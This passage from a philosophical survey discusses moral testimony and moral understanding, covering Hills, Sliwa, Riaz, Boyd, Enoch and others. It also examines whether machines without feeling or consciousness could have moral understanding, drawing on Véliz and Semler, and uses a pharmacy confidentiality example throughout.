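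Graff could answer that Wittgenstein's pupil also looked competent until he reached 1000. A model may agree with people about familiar cases but depart from them in a case nobody has written about. Another person might do the same, but people share needs and reactions that give some assurance about how others will go on. With a machine, we have to rely much more on its record, so tests need to include unusual cases as well as familiar ones. The success of language models shows that a machine can learn a good deal about what matters to people without living a human life, though how far that learning extends is an empirical question.

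Graff allows that machines might be useful in restricted areas of public morality, where moral sensitivity matters less. A pharmacy's rules about consent come close to such an area. A machine could learn them and handle most calls well, but it could still miss dangers the rules do not cover.

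## Is moral understanding more than moral knowledge?

McGrath supposes that people can gain moral knowledge in all the ways they gain other knowledge. If so, taking someone's word about right and wrong should be as ordinary as taking their word about train times, but many philosophers think it is not. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes it. Suppose she then gives up meat for that reason alone.

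Suppose Eleanor gives up meat because a friend tells her that eating it is wrong. Even if the friend is right and Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, relying on the friend's word seems to leave something out, though nobody would think less of her for relying on it to catch a train. Philosophers use the term "deference" for believing something purely because someone else does. Hills's survey *Moral Testimony* (2013) calls the friend's remark "pure" moral testimony because it comes without reasons. Nobody objects to asking a friend for arguments and then weighing them, which is not deference.

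Moral sceptics might say that Eleanor gained nothing because there is no moral knowledge to gain. Hills replies that a sceptic ought to stop making moral judgments, whereas people who refuse to defer want to make the judgment themselves. Pointing out that reliable moral advisers are hard to find does not help either, because the disagreements that give Eleanor reason to doubt her friend's judgment also give her reason to doubt her own.

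### The abilities on Hills's list

Hills thinks that Eleanor lacks moral understanding. Let *p* be a moral proposition and *q* the reason why it is true. To understand why *p*, a person must correctly judge that *p* is true and that *q* is the reason, and must also have six abilities. In the pharmacy case, *p* could be that it would be wrong to tell the husband what his wife takes, and *q* that he would hurt her if he knew. A similar proposition, *p′*, is that it would be wrong to send a reminder to the couple's shared phone, and its reason, *q′*, is that he reads the messages.

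| Ability | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | The assistant can follow the manager's account of why she must not tell him |
| Explain why *p* in one's own words | She can explain it to a colleague without repeating the manager's sentence |
| Conclude that *p*, or probably *p*, from *q* | Told only that he would hurt his wife if he knew, she concludes that she must not tell him |
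| Conclude that *p′*, or probably *p′*, from *q′* | Told that he reads the messages, she concludes that she must not send the reminder |
| Given *p*, supply *q* | Told only that she must not tell him, she works out why |
| Given *p′*, supply *q′* | Told only that she must not send the reminder, she works out why |

A person can know why an act is wrong without having all of these abilities. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (Sliwa, 2017) examines at length an example from Hills. Eleanor's friend Mary, who has thought a great deal about vegetarianism, tells her that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If that is correct and Eleanor believes it, she knows that eating meat is wrong and why. But she has no idea what to say about fish, or about animals that live in better conditions. Eleanor could repeat Mary's explanation if asked, so the abilities that involve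 similar cases reveal most about what she lacks.

These abilities resemble practical skills, which people usually have to practise to acquire. Nobody learns to swim just by hearing how it works. In a later paper with the same main title, Hills (2019) distinguishes two methods of teaching. Transmission is ordinary learning from testimony and gives the learner second-hand knowledge, while propagation gives first-hand knowledge. In *Understanding Why* (2016), she applies her account to understanding in general and describes the abilities as providing a kind of cognitive control.

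Hills also argues that people can understand without knowing. Suppose a school hands out history textbooks that are all badly wrong except for one, and a pupil gets the accurate copy by chance. She reads that Stalin was responsible for the deaths of millions and concludes that he was evil. Her belief about the deaths is true only by luck, so on Hills's view she does not know why he was evil. But she has the right reason and can apply it to similar cases, so Hills thinks she understands why. Grimm holds that this kind of luck rules out understanding as well as knowledge.

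### Virtue and acting for the right reasons

Understanding helps people make true judgments in other cases, but that does not explain why Eleanor's conduct seems lacking in this case, where she has the right answer. Hills explains this by appealing to moral worth. An action is morally worthy if it is right and the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.

Kant compared two shopkeepers who give customers the correct change, one from duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he doesn't act on what makes the action right, such as the customer's claim to the money. Eleanor is in the same position, because she responds to Mary's verdict and has never considered the animals' suffering. The difference between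 doing the right thing and doing it for the reasons that make it right is close to the difference between moral performance and moral competence.

Hills also connects understanding with virtue. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* traces this connection to Aristotle, who compared the virtuous person to a carpenter's rule, by which others can measure what is true. For Hills, the virtuous person is her own moral compass rather than someone who merely has access to one. The virtuous person will still discuss hard problems with friends, because that exercises her understanding.

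It doesn't follow that everyone should imitate her. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop after one should perhaps not start. Similarly, Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone reliable and do what that person says. Deference then falls short of the ideal but is sometimes justified.

Eleanor can also accept the argument and still believe her friend now and think about the reasons later. She loses no understanding by believing her friend, since she had none to begin with. The value of understanding gives her a good reason to go beyond testimony, but a much weaker reason to refuse it.

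### Understanding as more knowledge

Paulina Sliwa denies that understanding is anything more than knowledge. She distinguishes the capacity for moral understanding from particular instances of it, as we might distinguish colour vision from seeing that an apple is red. In her view, the capacity is the ability to know right from wrong. Each instance consists of knowledge, and someone understands why an act is wrong when they know enough about why it is wrong.

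Sliwa uses this distinction to answer the textbook case. Suppose someone looks at a box shaped like a red apple and believes that there is a red apple in front of her. Her belief is true because a real one is hidden inside the box. She has used her eyesight to form a true belief, but she has not seen the apple. Likewise, the pupil has used her capacity for moral understanding to form a true belief about Stalin, but her belief is not an instance of moral understanding. Sliwa thinks people are inclined to credit the pupil with understanding because her capacity for it is obvious.

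Sliwa also points out that it sounds strange to say "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil." Hills considers this merely an unusual thing to say, but "the queen wears a hat made of pickles" is also unusual and doesn't sound like a contradiction, as the Stalin sentence does. Sliwa cites experiments by Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo, who found no evidence that people attribute understanding more readily than knowledge in cases involving luck. These experiments are evidence about how people use the words, so Hills could give up the word "understanding" and still maintain that the pupil has something valuable. But she claims to be describing what people ordinarily call understanding, so the evidence counts against her.

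Sliwa's harder task is to explain the difference between Eleanor and Mary, who both know that eating meat is wrong because farming is cruel. Sliwa answers that Mary knows more. She suggests measuring knowledge by the possibilities a person can distinguish and rule out, rather than by the number of truths they believe, because there is no good way to count truths. Someone who learns that it was a dark and stormy night could be said to have learned one thing, or three, or more. Mary knows that farming could be cruel through crowded stalls, the wrong diet, the separation of mothers from their young or a painful death, and she knows which of these actually happen. Eleanor knows only that the animals suffer somehow.

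This also explains why testimony often fails to pass on everything the speaker knows. Suppose a doctor tells two people that their friend died of small cell lung cancer, and both believe it. One is also a doctor, so she can now rule out large cell cancer. The other has never heard of either type, and learns little more than that it was lung cancer and not a heart attack.

Grimm raises a difficulty for the view that understanding is just more knowledge. If it were, enough testimony should produce it, but a student can accept, on a teacher's word, every step of a mathematical proof and every statement about how the steps fit together, and still not see why the theorem is true. Sliwa answers that someone can accept a sentence as true without knowing what it expresses. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Before "stalking" became a common term in the early 1990s, a victim might have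 known very well how someone was wronging her but been unable to explain it to others.

Sliwa uses two further cases to argue that moral understanding depends more on how much people know than on whether they drew the conclusion themselves. Yasmin half remembers a radio documentary that called farming cruel and infers that eating meat is wrong. She reasoned for herself, but she knows so little that the animal rights activists she has just joined would not say she understands. Samir is unsure whether to tell a friend that he has a bad feeling about the friend's new boyfriend. He sees that honesty might protect his friend but might also end the friendship, and he cannot tell which matters more. Someone he trusts tells him, correctly, that his friend's well-being does. Sliwa thinks Samir now understands why he should speak, although someone else did the weighing. A follower of Hills could reply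 that Samir understands each consideration but not why one outweighs the other, and that he may be just as unsure the next time he faces such a choice.

According to Sliwa, how much knowledge is enough for understanding depends on the context. People may call a drawer empty when it has no junk in it, although it would not count as empty next to a vacuum chamber. Similarly, a philosopher can claim at a dinner party to understand why smoking causes cancer, but would hesitate to say so at a conference of lung specialists. People can therefore say that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why, because they are comparing her with Mary.

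Amber Riaz defends a stricter reduction in *Moral Understanding and Knowledge* (2015). She holds that understanding why an act is wrong is just knowing why it is wrong, with no separate state of grasping, and that people who know why already have the abilities Hills describes. On this view, if Eleanor cannot say anything about fish, she knows less about why eating meat is wrong than Hills assumes.

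Riaz's view is simpler than Sliwa's but harder to reconcile with how people talk about knowledge. A child may learn from a physicist that the sky is blue because air scatters blue light more than red. Most people would say that the child knows why the sky is blue, even if she has no idea why sunsets are red. Riaz has to say either that she does not know why the sky is blue or that she already understands a little. The second answer is more plausible, but then the interesting difference is between a little understanding and a lot, and Sliwa's account starts from that difference.

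### The reminder

Suppose the manager tells the new assistant that it would be wrong to tell the husband because he would hurt his wife, and the assistant believes this. That afternoon, the computer suggests sending the couple's shared phone a reminder that names the medicine, and the assistant approves it.

Hills would say that the assistant knew why it was wrong to tell the husband but did not understand why, since she could not apply the reason to a similar case. Sliwa would say that the assistant knew too little. She might not have known that he reads the messages, or might have thought that the danger was in speaking to him rather than in his finding out. Riaz would doubt that the assistant knew why it was wrong, except in the thinnest sense.

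So far the reductionists seem to have the better explanation, because theirs shows what to tell the assistant. But suppose the manager had already told her that the husband reads every message, that the reminder names the medicine, and that he will hurt his wife if he finds out, no matter how. The assistant believes all of this and approves the reminder anyway, because she thinks of reminders as routine and never puts the facts together. Sliwa can correctly say that the assistant does not know the reminder is dangerous, but the assistant has everything she needs to work it out.

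Lewis Carroll told a story in 1895 about a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true then the conclusion is true, but the tortoise still does not draw the conclusion. Adding premises will never be enough, because he still has to infer the conclusion from them. The assistant's mistake is similar, and it supports Hills's claim that moral understanding involves being able to use what one knows.

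Sliwa can accept this. She defines the capacity for moral understanding as an ability to gain moral knowledge, and the assistant's ability is evidently weak. If the assistant had put the facts together, she would have known that the reminder was wrong and why. The case shows that knowledge of the original case is not enough for good judgment in the next one, but not that understanding, once achieved, is anything other than knowledge. Hills suggests that the most significant question is whether understanding differs from ordinary knowledge in ways that affect what people can learn from testimony. On that question, she and Sliwa are closer than they may seem, since both think that hearing the right sentence is often not enough.

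Hills and Sliwa disagree more sharply about people who judge well but explain badly. Sliwa describes Julie, who is honest and kind and reliably does the right thing because she responds to what matters in a situation. When people ask her why something is right, she shrugs and says it just is. If Julie worked at the pharmacy, she would never send that reminder, but she could not tell a trainee what was wrong with it. By Hills's standard, she lacks understanding because she cannot explain. Sliwa thinks she has a great deal of it and can even be a good adviser, since her questions draw people's attention to things they had missed. Sliwa also mentions the reverse case, philosophers who reason very well about equality but don't notice the unequal treatment of women around them.

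Julie is clearly the better colleague for keeping the woman safe, and it seems harsh to say that Julie does not understand what she is doing. But she lacks the abilities the pharmacy would need in someone who writes its rules or answers a complaint. Hills could also make her requirement easier to meet, since "He'd see it" is an explanation. If someone could not say even that much, we would wonder what she was responding to.

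Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, questions an assumption behind this dispute, shared by most recent writers, that moral understanding is understanding why some moral proposition is true. Dishaw proposes that it is instead understanding how a fact supports an action. This seems to fit Julie, who sees that the woman's fear counts against sending the message, even if she never thinks about why a proposition is true.

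### Howell and Callahan on what knowledge leaves out

Robert Howell offers a different diagnosis in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014). He imagines an app that gives the right answer to any moral question. A user who wonders whether to eat a steak types in the question and does what the app recommends. Howell accepts that the user can gain moral knowledge this way and that the user's action need not be wrong, but he thinks the problem lies in the user's character.

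As Hills explains Howell's view, virtue involves dispositions to feel and act well, which must fit with each other and with the person's beliefs. Someone who has to ask the app whether to help people in need apparently lacked the feelings that would have led them to the answer, and the answer does not supply those feelings. The user may now know that helping is right but have no wish to help, and may not "just see" that it is right the way most people do. The new belief may also be unconnected to the user's other moral beliefs.

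Hills objects that deference is not the only source of such gaps. People who see for themselves that they should help can still not care very much, and people can be moved to help because someone told them to. Taking a reliable adviser's word might also be the first step towards a more integrated character. These replies are persuasive against a ban on using the app, but less so against Howell's main point that a person who needs it for simple questions already lacks something its answers alone will not provide.

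Laura Frances Callahan argues in *Moral Testimony: A Re-Conceived Understanding Explanation* (2018) that full moral understanding engages a person's emotions and motives as well as their intellect. An assistant might pass every test on Hills's list, correctly explaining why the reminder and several similar messages would be dangerous, and still be indifferent to whether anyone gets hurt. Hills has to say that this assistant understands but lacks some other part of virtue, whereas Callahan can say that it does not fully understand. On her view, someone who fully appreciated the danger would be troubled by it.

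This explains why deference seems worse in ethics than in geography. A person can understand why a mountain is as high as it is without feeling anything about its height. In a related explanation, Guy Fletcher ties moral judgment to feelings that are hard to acquire by taking someone's word.

However, people can lose the feelings and apparently keep the understanding. Someone who is severely depressed may feel nothing about cruelty that used to appal her, and may lack the motivation to act against it. She can still explain what is wrong with it and recognise new instances, and it would be odd to say she has forgotten why it is wrong. Callahan can answer that the depressed person's understanding is less than full, but Callahan and Hills may then be describing different ideals. Whether the relevant feelings require consciousness is a separate question.

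### The case for deferring

In an earlier paper, *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), Sliwa argues that moral testimony poses no special problem, and that the cases that make it look bad have other things wrong with them. Sam sees a drowning child and cannot decide whether to ruin his expensive suit by saving her, so he telephones a friend, who tells him to save her. This is disturbing because Sam needed to ask. Given that he did not know, calling someone with better judgment was the best thing he could do. Ignorance about non-moral facts can be just as disturbing, as when a sexist has seen plenty of evidence that women are as intelligent as men but believes it only when a male friend tells him so.

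Eleanor's question is not an obvious one, so Sliwa explains her case differently, as a problem of controversy. Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, and another friend who was just as reliable in general might have told Eleanor the opposite. The owner of a possible Monet has the same problem if experts are divided about the painting and he believes the first one he calls.

More ordinary examples seem harmless. An engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents to pay more towards the wedding, and worry that self-interest will bias their answer. A journalist about to leave for a dangerous region cannot decide whether keeping the details from her family would be lying. Both the couple and the journalist ask friends whose judgment they trust. Some people are also better than others at noticing certain wrongs. Karen Jones describes Peter, who sincerely opposes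 sexism but is bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. When women he has reason to trust tell him that a man is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why.

Hills would class many of these cases as advice, which people assess for themselves, rather than testimony, which they simply believe. Sliwa replies that assessing the answer would sometimes defeat the purpose of asking. If the couple think it over again, their interests may lead them back to the answer they wanted.

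David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that refusing to defer can itself be wrong, because it exposes other people to a greater risk. His example is a person who has tended to support his country's wars at the start and regret it later, while a friend saw from the start that they were unjust. When the next war begins, he ought to take the friend's view. If his own judgment is right in 70 cases out of 100 and his friend's in 90, he will make 20 more mistakes by always relying on himself than by deferring. It would be self-indulgent to make those mistakes so that the judgments would be his own.

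Hills allows deference when a person's judgment is poor, so she can accept the arithmetic and still say that the act lacks moral worth. Enoch and Sliwa reply that a person who asks for help to avoid doing wrong is already acting for a good moral reason. Julia Markovits goes further, arguing that moral advice might give a person a good reason to act, just as a doctor's word gives a patient a good reason to take a medicine. Hills objects that this makes it hard to distinguish the expert, who responds to the facts about the medicine, from the patient, who responds to the expert.

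McGrath counts testimony as a source of moral knowledge, but she had earlier raised the problem of how to identify a moral expert. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but we can check a moral adviser only by making moral judgments of our own. She also saw a puzzle for moral realists, who believe in moral facts. If such facts exist and some people know more of them than others, deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. Sliwa answers the problem about experts by pointing out that it applies equally to trusting ourselves, and that we can check mathematicians only by doing mathematics or trusting other mathematicians. McGrath's point still matters in practice, because someone with very poor judgment may also be bad at choosing advisers.

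Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, asks philosophers to take seriously a much stronger claim, that testimony is the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs. He argues that if people could reach moral truths by intuition alone, we should expect child prodigies in ethics as well as in mathematics, but there are apparently none. The obvious objection is that the first person to give moral testimony had nobody to learn from. Jones replies that this is a problem only if speakers must already have the knowledge they pass on. Even if that reply works, the absence of prodigies has another explanation, because ethics takes experience that children have not had.

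Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore a position between accepting and rejecting deference, on which people should never form a moral belief on someone's word but may sometimes revise one. If a diner calculates her share of a bill as £17.88 and nine others get £17.99, she should be less sure of her calculation. Similarly, a person who thinks eating meat is permissible might become less certain when a friend who knows the same facts disagrees. The worry about understanding does not rule this out, because someone who only loses confidence has not adopted a new belief that she doesn't understand. However, Lee and colleagues tentatively conclude that moral testimony may not call for revision in every case where other testimony does, which would count somewhat against this position.

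### When the listener already has the reasons

Both critics and defenders of deference tend to assume that a listener contributes little except trust. Kenneth Boyd rejects this assumption in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. He sets out the case against moral testimony as follows:

1. A judgment or action has moral worth only if the person understands why the moral claim behind it is true.
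2. Testimony is not a source of moral understanding.
3. So testimony cannot put a person in the position that morally worthy judgment and action require.

Boyd accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and rejects the second. In one of his examples, Sarah knows that hitting her sister is wrong because it would hurt her sister, but she has not thought about her brother's pain. She hits him, and their mother tells her that this is just as wrong as hitting her sister. Sarah already sees how the pain makes hitting wrong, so she can fit the new information into her existing structure of reasons. Boyd calls such testimony cooperative, because what the listener already grasps plays a significant part in explaining and justifying what she comes to understand. When the listener's existing grasp plays only a small part, as when Sam telephones about the drowning child, the testimony is mainly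 deferential.

The listener needs more than a reason supplied by the speaker. Andreas Mogensen imagines Danielle, whose friend tells her that a war is unjust and explains why. Danielle trusts the friend on both points. This seems no better than trusting the friend only that the war is unjust. Boyd agrees, because Danielle contributes almost nothing of her own. He concludes that whatever is wrong in such cases is a problem with deference, not with testimony in general.

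Someone might object that Sarah's mother only gives her a premise, and that Sarah reaches the understanding by her own inference. If a colleague describes bad working conditions and I conclude that I ought to join the union, I reach that conclusion by my own reasoning. Boyd answers that Sarah's understanding depends on her mother's authority, and that Sarah would lose it if she stopped trusting her mother. He contrasts her with a logic student who completes a proof after a hint from her professor. The student would still understand the proof if she learned that the professor had not been listening.

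This answer creates a difficulty. Once Sarah thinks about her brother's pain, she can presumably see for herself why hitting him is wrong, and she would still see it even if she stopped trusting her mother. In that case she resembles the logic student. If she would stop believing it without her mother's authority, it is less clear that she understood. Boyd may therefore be wrong to call the testimony a source of understanding in the strict sense, but he is right that one sentence from another person can produce understanding in someone who is ready for it.

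Suppose the pharmacy manager says, "Don't send the reminder, for the same reason you didn't tell him." That is enough explanation for an assistant who already grasps why telling the husband would endanger his wife, but an assistant who has only memorised the earlier instruction just gets another instruction to memorise. Both assistants have the same true belief about the reminder. The views in this debate differ on what else they would need for moral understanding, and on whether the manager could supply it by telling them.

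| View | What it adds to true moral belief | Can someone's word supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge, on the usual analysis | Suitable justification, without the luck in Gettier's cases | Yes, if the listener has good grounds for trusting a reliable speaker |
| Hills | A grasp of the reasons, which consists of abilities to explain and infer in this case and similar ones | Not usually, because the abilities take practice |
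| Sliwa | Enough knowledge of why the belief is true | Sometimes, depending on what the listener already knows |
| Riaz | Knowledge of why the belief is true, which brings the abilities with it | Only if it gives the listener that knowledge and not just a sentence to repeat |
| Howell | For virtue, feelings, motives and other beliefs that fit the belief | Not by itself |
| Callahan | For full understanding, emotional and motivational engagement as well as a grasp of the reasons | Not by itself |
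| Boyd | A grasp of how the reasons support the belief, and some ability to use it | Yes, if the listener already grasps closely related reasons |

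## Does moral understanding require feeling or a life of one's own?

A machine might have all six abilities Hills lists. It could explain why a reminder on the shared phone would endanger the woman and spot the same danger in a receipt. Many people would still doubt that it understood. They might point out that it has never been frightened or hurt, that it may not care what happens to her, or that it has no life of its own to give weight to what it says about hers.

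These doubts concern experience, motivation and personal history, which do not always occur together. A callous man feels pain and has a past, but other people's suffering does not move him. In a story by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of him. Many people would expect the copy to feel and care as he did, although it has no past. Davidson thought that without a past it would not even have thoughts. A machine might protect people consistently while feeling nothing.

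Feeling or a life of one's own might be necessary for moral agency or moral authority without being necessary for moral understanding. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent roughly as an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. That takes more than moral understanding, so a machine might fail to be a moral agent for reasons unrelated to its understanding. It might also understand a situation but lack moral authority, the standing that gives a person's moral advice its weight.

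### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary exact duplicate of a person that has no experiences. It complains about the weather and cries at sad films, but there is nothing it is like to be it. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray a friend just as people do, but it would never feel guilt or compassion. Véliz thinks that it would not be a moral agent and that algorithms are not either, because they resemble zombies in the relevant way. Her argument concerns sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain:

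1. An agent is morally responsible only if it has moral understanding.
2. To understand what it means to inflict pain on someone, an agent must know from experience what pain is like.
3. Moral zombies and algorithms experience nothing.
4. So they lack this understanding and are not morally responsible.

Véliz writes that for a system that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list with numbers attached. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to move off her foot because it is hurting her, and it moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping doesn't know what aching arms feel like, so the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason.

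Véliz argues that an agent needs some sense of pleasure and pain to be able to imagine the effects of its actions and flinch at the thought of hurting someone. It need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

Véliz admits that the third premise is open to doubt, because nobody can prove that algorithms feel nothing. She replies that nobody can prove this of rocks either, and that there is not enough evidence to think that algorithms or rocks can feel. Her argument would not apply to a machine that turned out to be sentient.

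Véliz also argues that people can reprogram an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. That was true of the chess programs and recruitment software she had in mind, but less clearly so of current language models. When a user points out something a model overlooked, the model often changes its answer without being reprogrammed. She could say that the model is responding to the words and not to the reason they express. But the model's behaviour does not establish that, so her case depends largely on the second premise.

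Her concern is partly practical, because the developers and companies responsible for an algorithm's harm may escape blame if people blame the algorithm instead. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine responsible, but it has no bearing on whether the machine understands what harm is.

### What Mary would learn about pain

Frank Jackson, who devised the case of Jill and the three drugs, also devised the best-known argument that we can learn some things only through experience. In it, Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's brains when they see a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time. Jackson argued in 1982 that she learns what seeing red is like, so the physical facts were not all the facts. He later gave up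 this conclusion, but philosophers still discuss the case.

Suppose instead that Mary has never felt pain or any other unpleasant sensation. She knows how nerves carry signals from an injury, how injured people behave and how much they will give up to make the pain stop. When she has her first headache, she seems to learn what pain is like. Philosophers disagree about what kind of learning this is, and their answers have different consequences for Véliz's second premise.

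| What Mary gains | What follows for moral understanding |
|---|---|
| A fact she did not know | She had been missing a fact about pain, perhaps the one that makes it bad |
| Abilities to recognise, remember and imagine pain | She knew the facts already, but imagining pain may help her see what matters |
| A new way of thinking about a fact she knew | She already knew what makes hurting people wrong, though not in the way others do |

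Only the first account directly supports Véliz, and even that support is incomplete. Before her headache, Mary could have warned the pharmacy assistant that the husband would hurt his wife, and she could have explained why that mattered. She would have had less to say if someone had asked why being hurt is bad. She could have answered that people desperately want pain to stop, but someone who has felt pain can add that they want it to stop because of how it feels. If that is the real explanation, Mary knew that pain was bad and knew much about its effects, but did not fully grasp why it was bad.

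Some people are born unable to feel pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, asked some of them to judge other people's pain. When they read about injuries, or saw injuries without seeing the victim's reaction, they tended to rate the pain lower than other participants did, and their ratings varied more. But when they looked at faces expressing pain, their ratings were similar to other people's. Experience of pain therefore seems to help people tell how much something hurts, but other evidence can partly take its place. These participants had presumably felt grief, fear and other distress, so the study cannot show what someone who had never felt anything would understand.

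### Semler's robot

Semler imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that is a moral agent. They cannot make it phenomenally conscious, but they can give it access consciousness, which makes information in one part of the system available for memory, reasoning and action in others. She argues that such a robot could have the four capacities most likely to require experience: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

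Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. People feel nothing in particular when they believe that Switzerland is a country, and a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without longing for it. Semler concludes that these states do not always involve experience. On the common view that a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action, a robot could have desires without feeling them.

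Moral concepts look harder, because the concept of pain seems to come from having been in pain. Semler answers that people use a different, third-personal concept when they think about other people's pain, and that the robot could have this concept. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody fully grasps the concept of wrongness without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences that sighted people make about colours, but not those that depend on how colours look. Semler thinks it is too strict to say that the woman has no concept of red. The woman could learn that blue calms people, and even why. Mary, too, seems to have the concept of red before she leaves her room.

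To be responsive to moral reasons, an agent must notice a morally relevant fact, treat it as counting for or against an action, and be able to choose differently if the facts are different. In one of Semler's examples, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He needs to notice that someone would get hurt and count that against the quick route. Véliz says that an agent must also feel moved by such a reason. Semler replies that people sometimes reach moral decisions by reasoning alone, and that fear or self-interest can lead them to the wrong decision.

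One of Semler's examples is less convincing. She describes a robot that believes helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and so helps. She says it acts for a moral reason. But like Hills's shopkeeper who acts on someone else's word, the robot responds to the verdict that helping is right, not to the stranger's need. Semler can repair the example, because she also argues that a nonconscious agent could want other people to be well off.

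### Understanding without experience

Semler distinguishes understanding from responsiveness to reasons. A person might follow a moral rulebook, give each consideration the weight the book prescribes and act on the result without seeing how the considerations are connected. She describes what this person lacks using Hills's list of abilities, which includes following an explanation, giving one and applying a reason to a new case. These all involve reasoning with moral concepts, and she argues that none of them requires experience.

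Callahan would object that such a list leaves out emotional engagement. Sliwa, too, thinks feelings can give people a fuller conception of what makes an act wrong. Semler points out that on Sliwa's account feelings are only one way to gain moral understanding. A robot without them would need to rely more on other sources, such as reasoning and what people tell it. Its understanding might be less rich, but Semler thinks it could still be enough for moral agency.

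She then asks how much people's understanding of each other depends on experience. No two people have exactly the same experiences, so moral understanding must extend beyond a person's own. Mel has been sad, but someone with severe depression could fairly object if Mel claimed to understand depression for that reason. A person who has never fled their country can see that being a refugee matters morally. Cillian may understand disloyalty better after a friend betrays him, but he understood enough beforehand to avoid betraying anyone. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

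Similarly, the philosopher Lidal Dror argues that people who don't suffer oppression can learn how it works, though those who do often know more about it. The fact that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, matters more morally than exactly what the hurt felt like.

Véliz's threshold is the natural reply to these cases. Mel, Cillian and the people who worry about octopuses are all conscious, and they may need some experience of their own before they can extend their understanding to others. Semler admits she cannot point to any being that has moral understanding without consciousness, so her conclusion is partly speculative. But she thinks her opponents need to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough to understand why causing it is wrong, and how a little acquaintance with pain could make it possible to understand the rest of morality.

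Her examples do not rule out Véliz's threshold. Mel's case shows that having been sad is not enough to understand depression, but some experience may still be necessary. And people may care about the octopus because they take its suffering to be something like their own pain. The revised story of Mary also suggests an answer to Semler's first demand: a being that has never felt anything may know that people hate pain without understanding what they hate about it.

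Her second demand is harder to meet. If a few headaches were enough to put someone in a position to understand exile and betrayal, then most of that understanding would come from reasoning and testimony, and a machine might be capable of both. Many wrongs also don't consist in suffering. In the hay fever version of the pharmacy call, telling the husband is wrong because the news was the woman's to give, and it would be wrong even if she never found out. It is hard to see why someone would need to have felt pain to understand that. The case for requiring experience is therefore strongest where the wrong consists in how something feels, and even there an agent without it may understand less rather than nothing.

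### Understanding and not caring

An amoralist is someone who judges that an act is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. She differs from a weak-willed person, who wants to do the right thing but wants something else more. The philosopher David Brink argues that amoralists are possible, and that moral judgment therefore doesn't guarantee motivation. But motivational internalists, whose view is unrelated to internalism about justification, think that someone who is completely unmoved has not really made a moral judgment.

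Michael Smith defends a version of internalism by comparing the amoralist to a blind person who uses colour words reliably with the help of a machine. We may doubt that the blind person has fully mastered these words. Similarly, when the amoralist calls something "wrong", she may mean only that other people call it wrong. Brink's supporters can reply that if she works out for herself that eating meat is wrong in a town where nobody thinks so, she cannot just be reporting local opinion.

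Many internalists, including Smith, accept that people who are not fully rational can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it, such as someone too depressed to act against cruelty. If a depressed person can lose motivation and still understand that cruelty is wrong, a machine's lack of motivation does not by itself show that it fails to understand.

Véliz bases her view of motivation on David Hume, who held that people need sentiments as well as beliefs to move them to act morally. But if a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action, Hume's point does not settle whether an agent has to feel anything. A pharmacy system might prioritize the woman's safety in every call, look for ways to protect her and resist a caller's pressure to drop the matter. It would then have something that functioned as concern, even if it felt none. Semler adds that most philosophers reject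 the idea that people act only for their own pleasure. If people can help others for the others' sake, the prospect of feeling good is not essential to moral motivation.

### What studies of psychopathy have found

Psychopaths, whose traits include callousness and a lack of remorse, might be real amoralists. Véliz, following the philosopher Neil Levy, holds that they know what other people consider wrong but do not appreciate moral reasons as such, though the evidence for this is mixed.

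Much of the research tests whether people distinguish, as young children do, between moral rules, such as not hitting people, and conventions, such as dress codes. Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, tested ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not clearly distinguish between the two kinds of rule. Surprisingly, they treated conventions as moral rules, saying that breaking them would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it. Blair suggested that they might have been trying to show that they had reformed. When explaining why an act was wrong, the psychopaths mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other patients did.

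Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, tested how well 109 prisoners could separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention, using a version of the task that made it harder to choose answers to make a good impression. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some specific traits and intelligence did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

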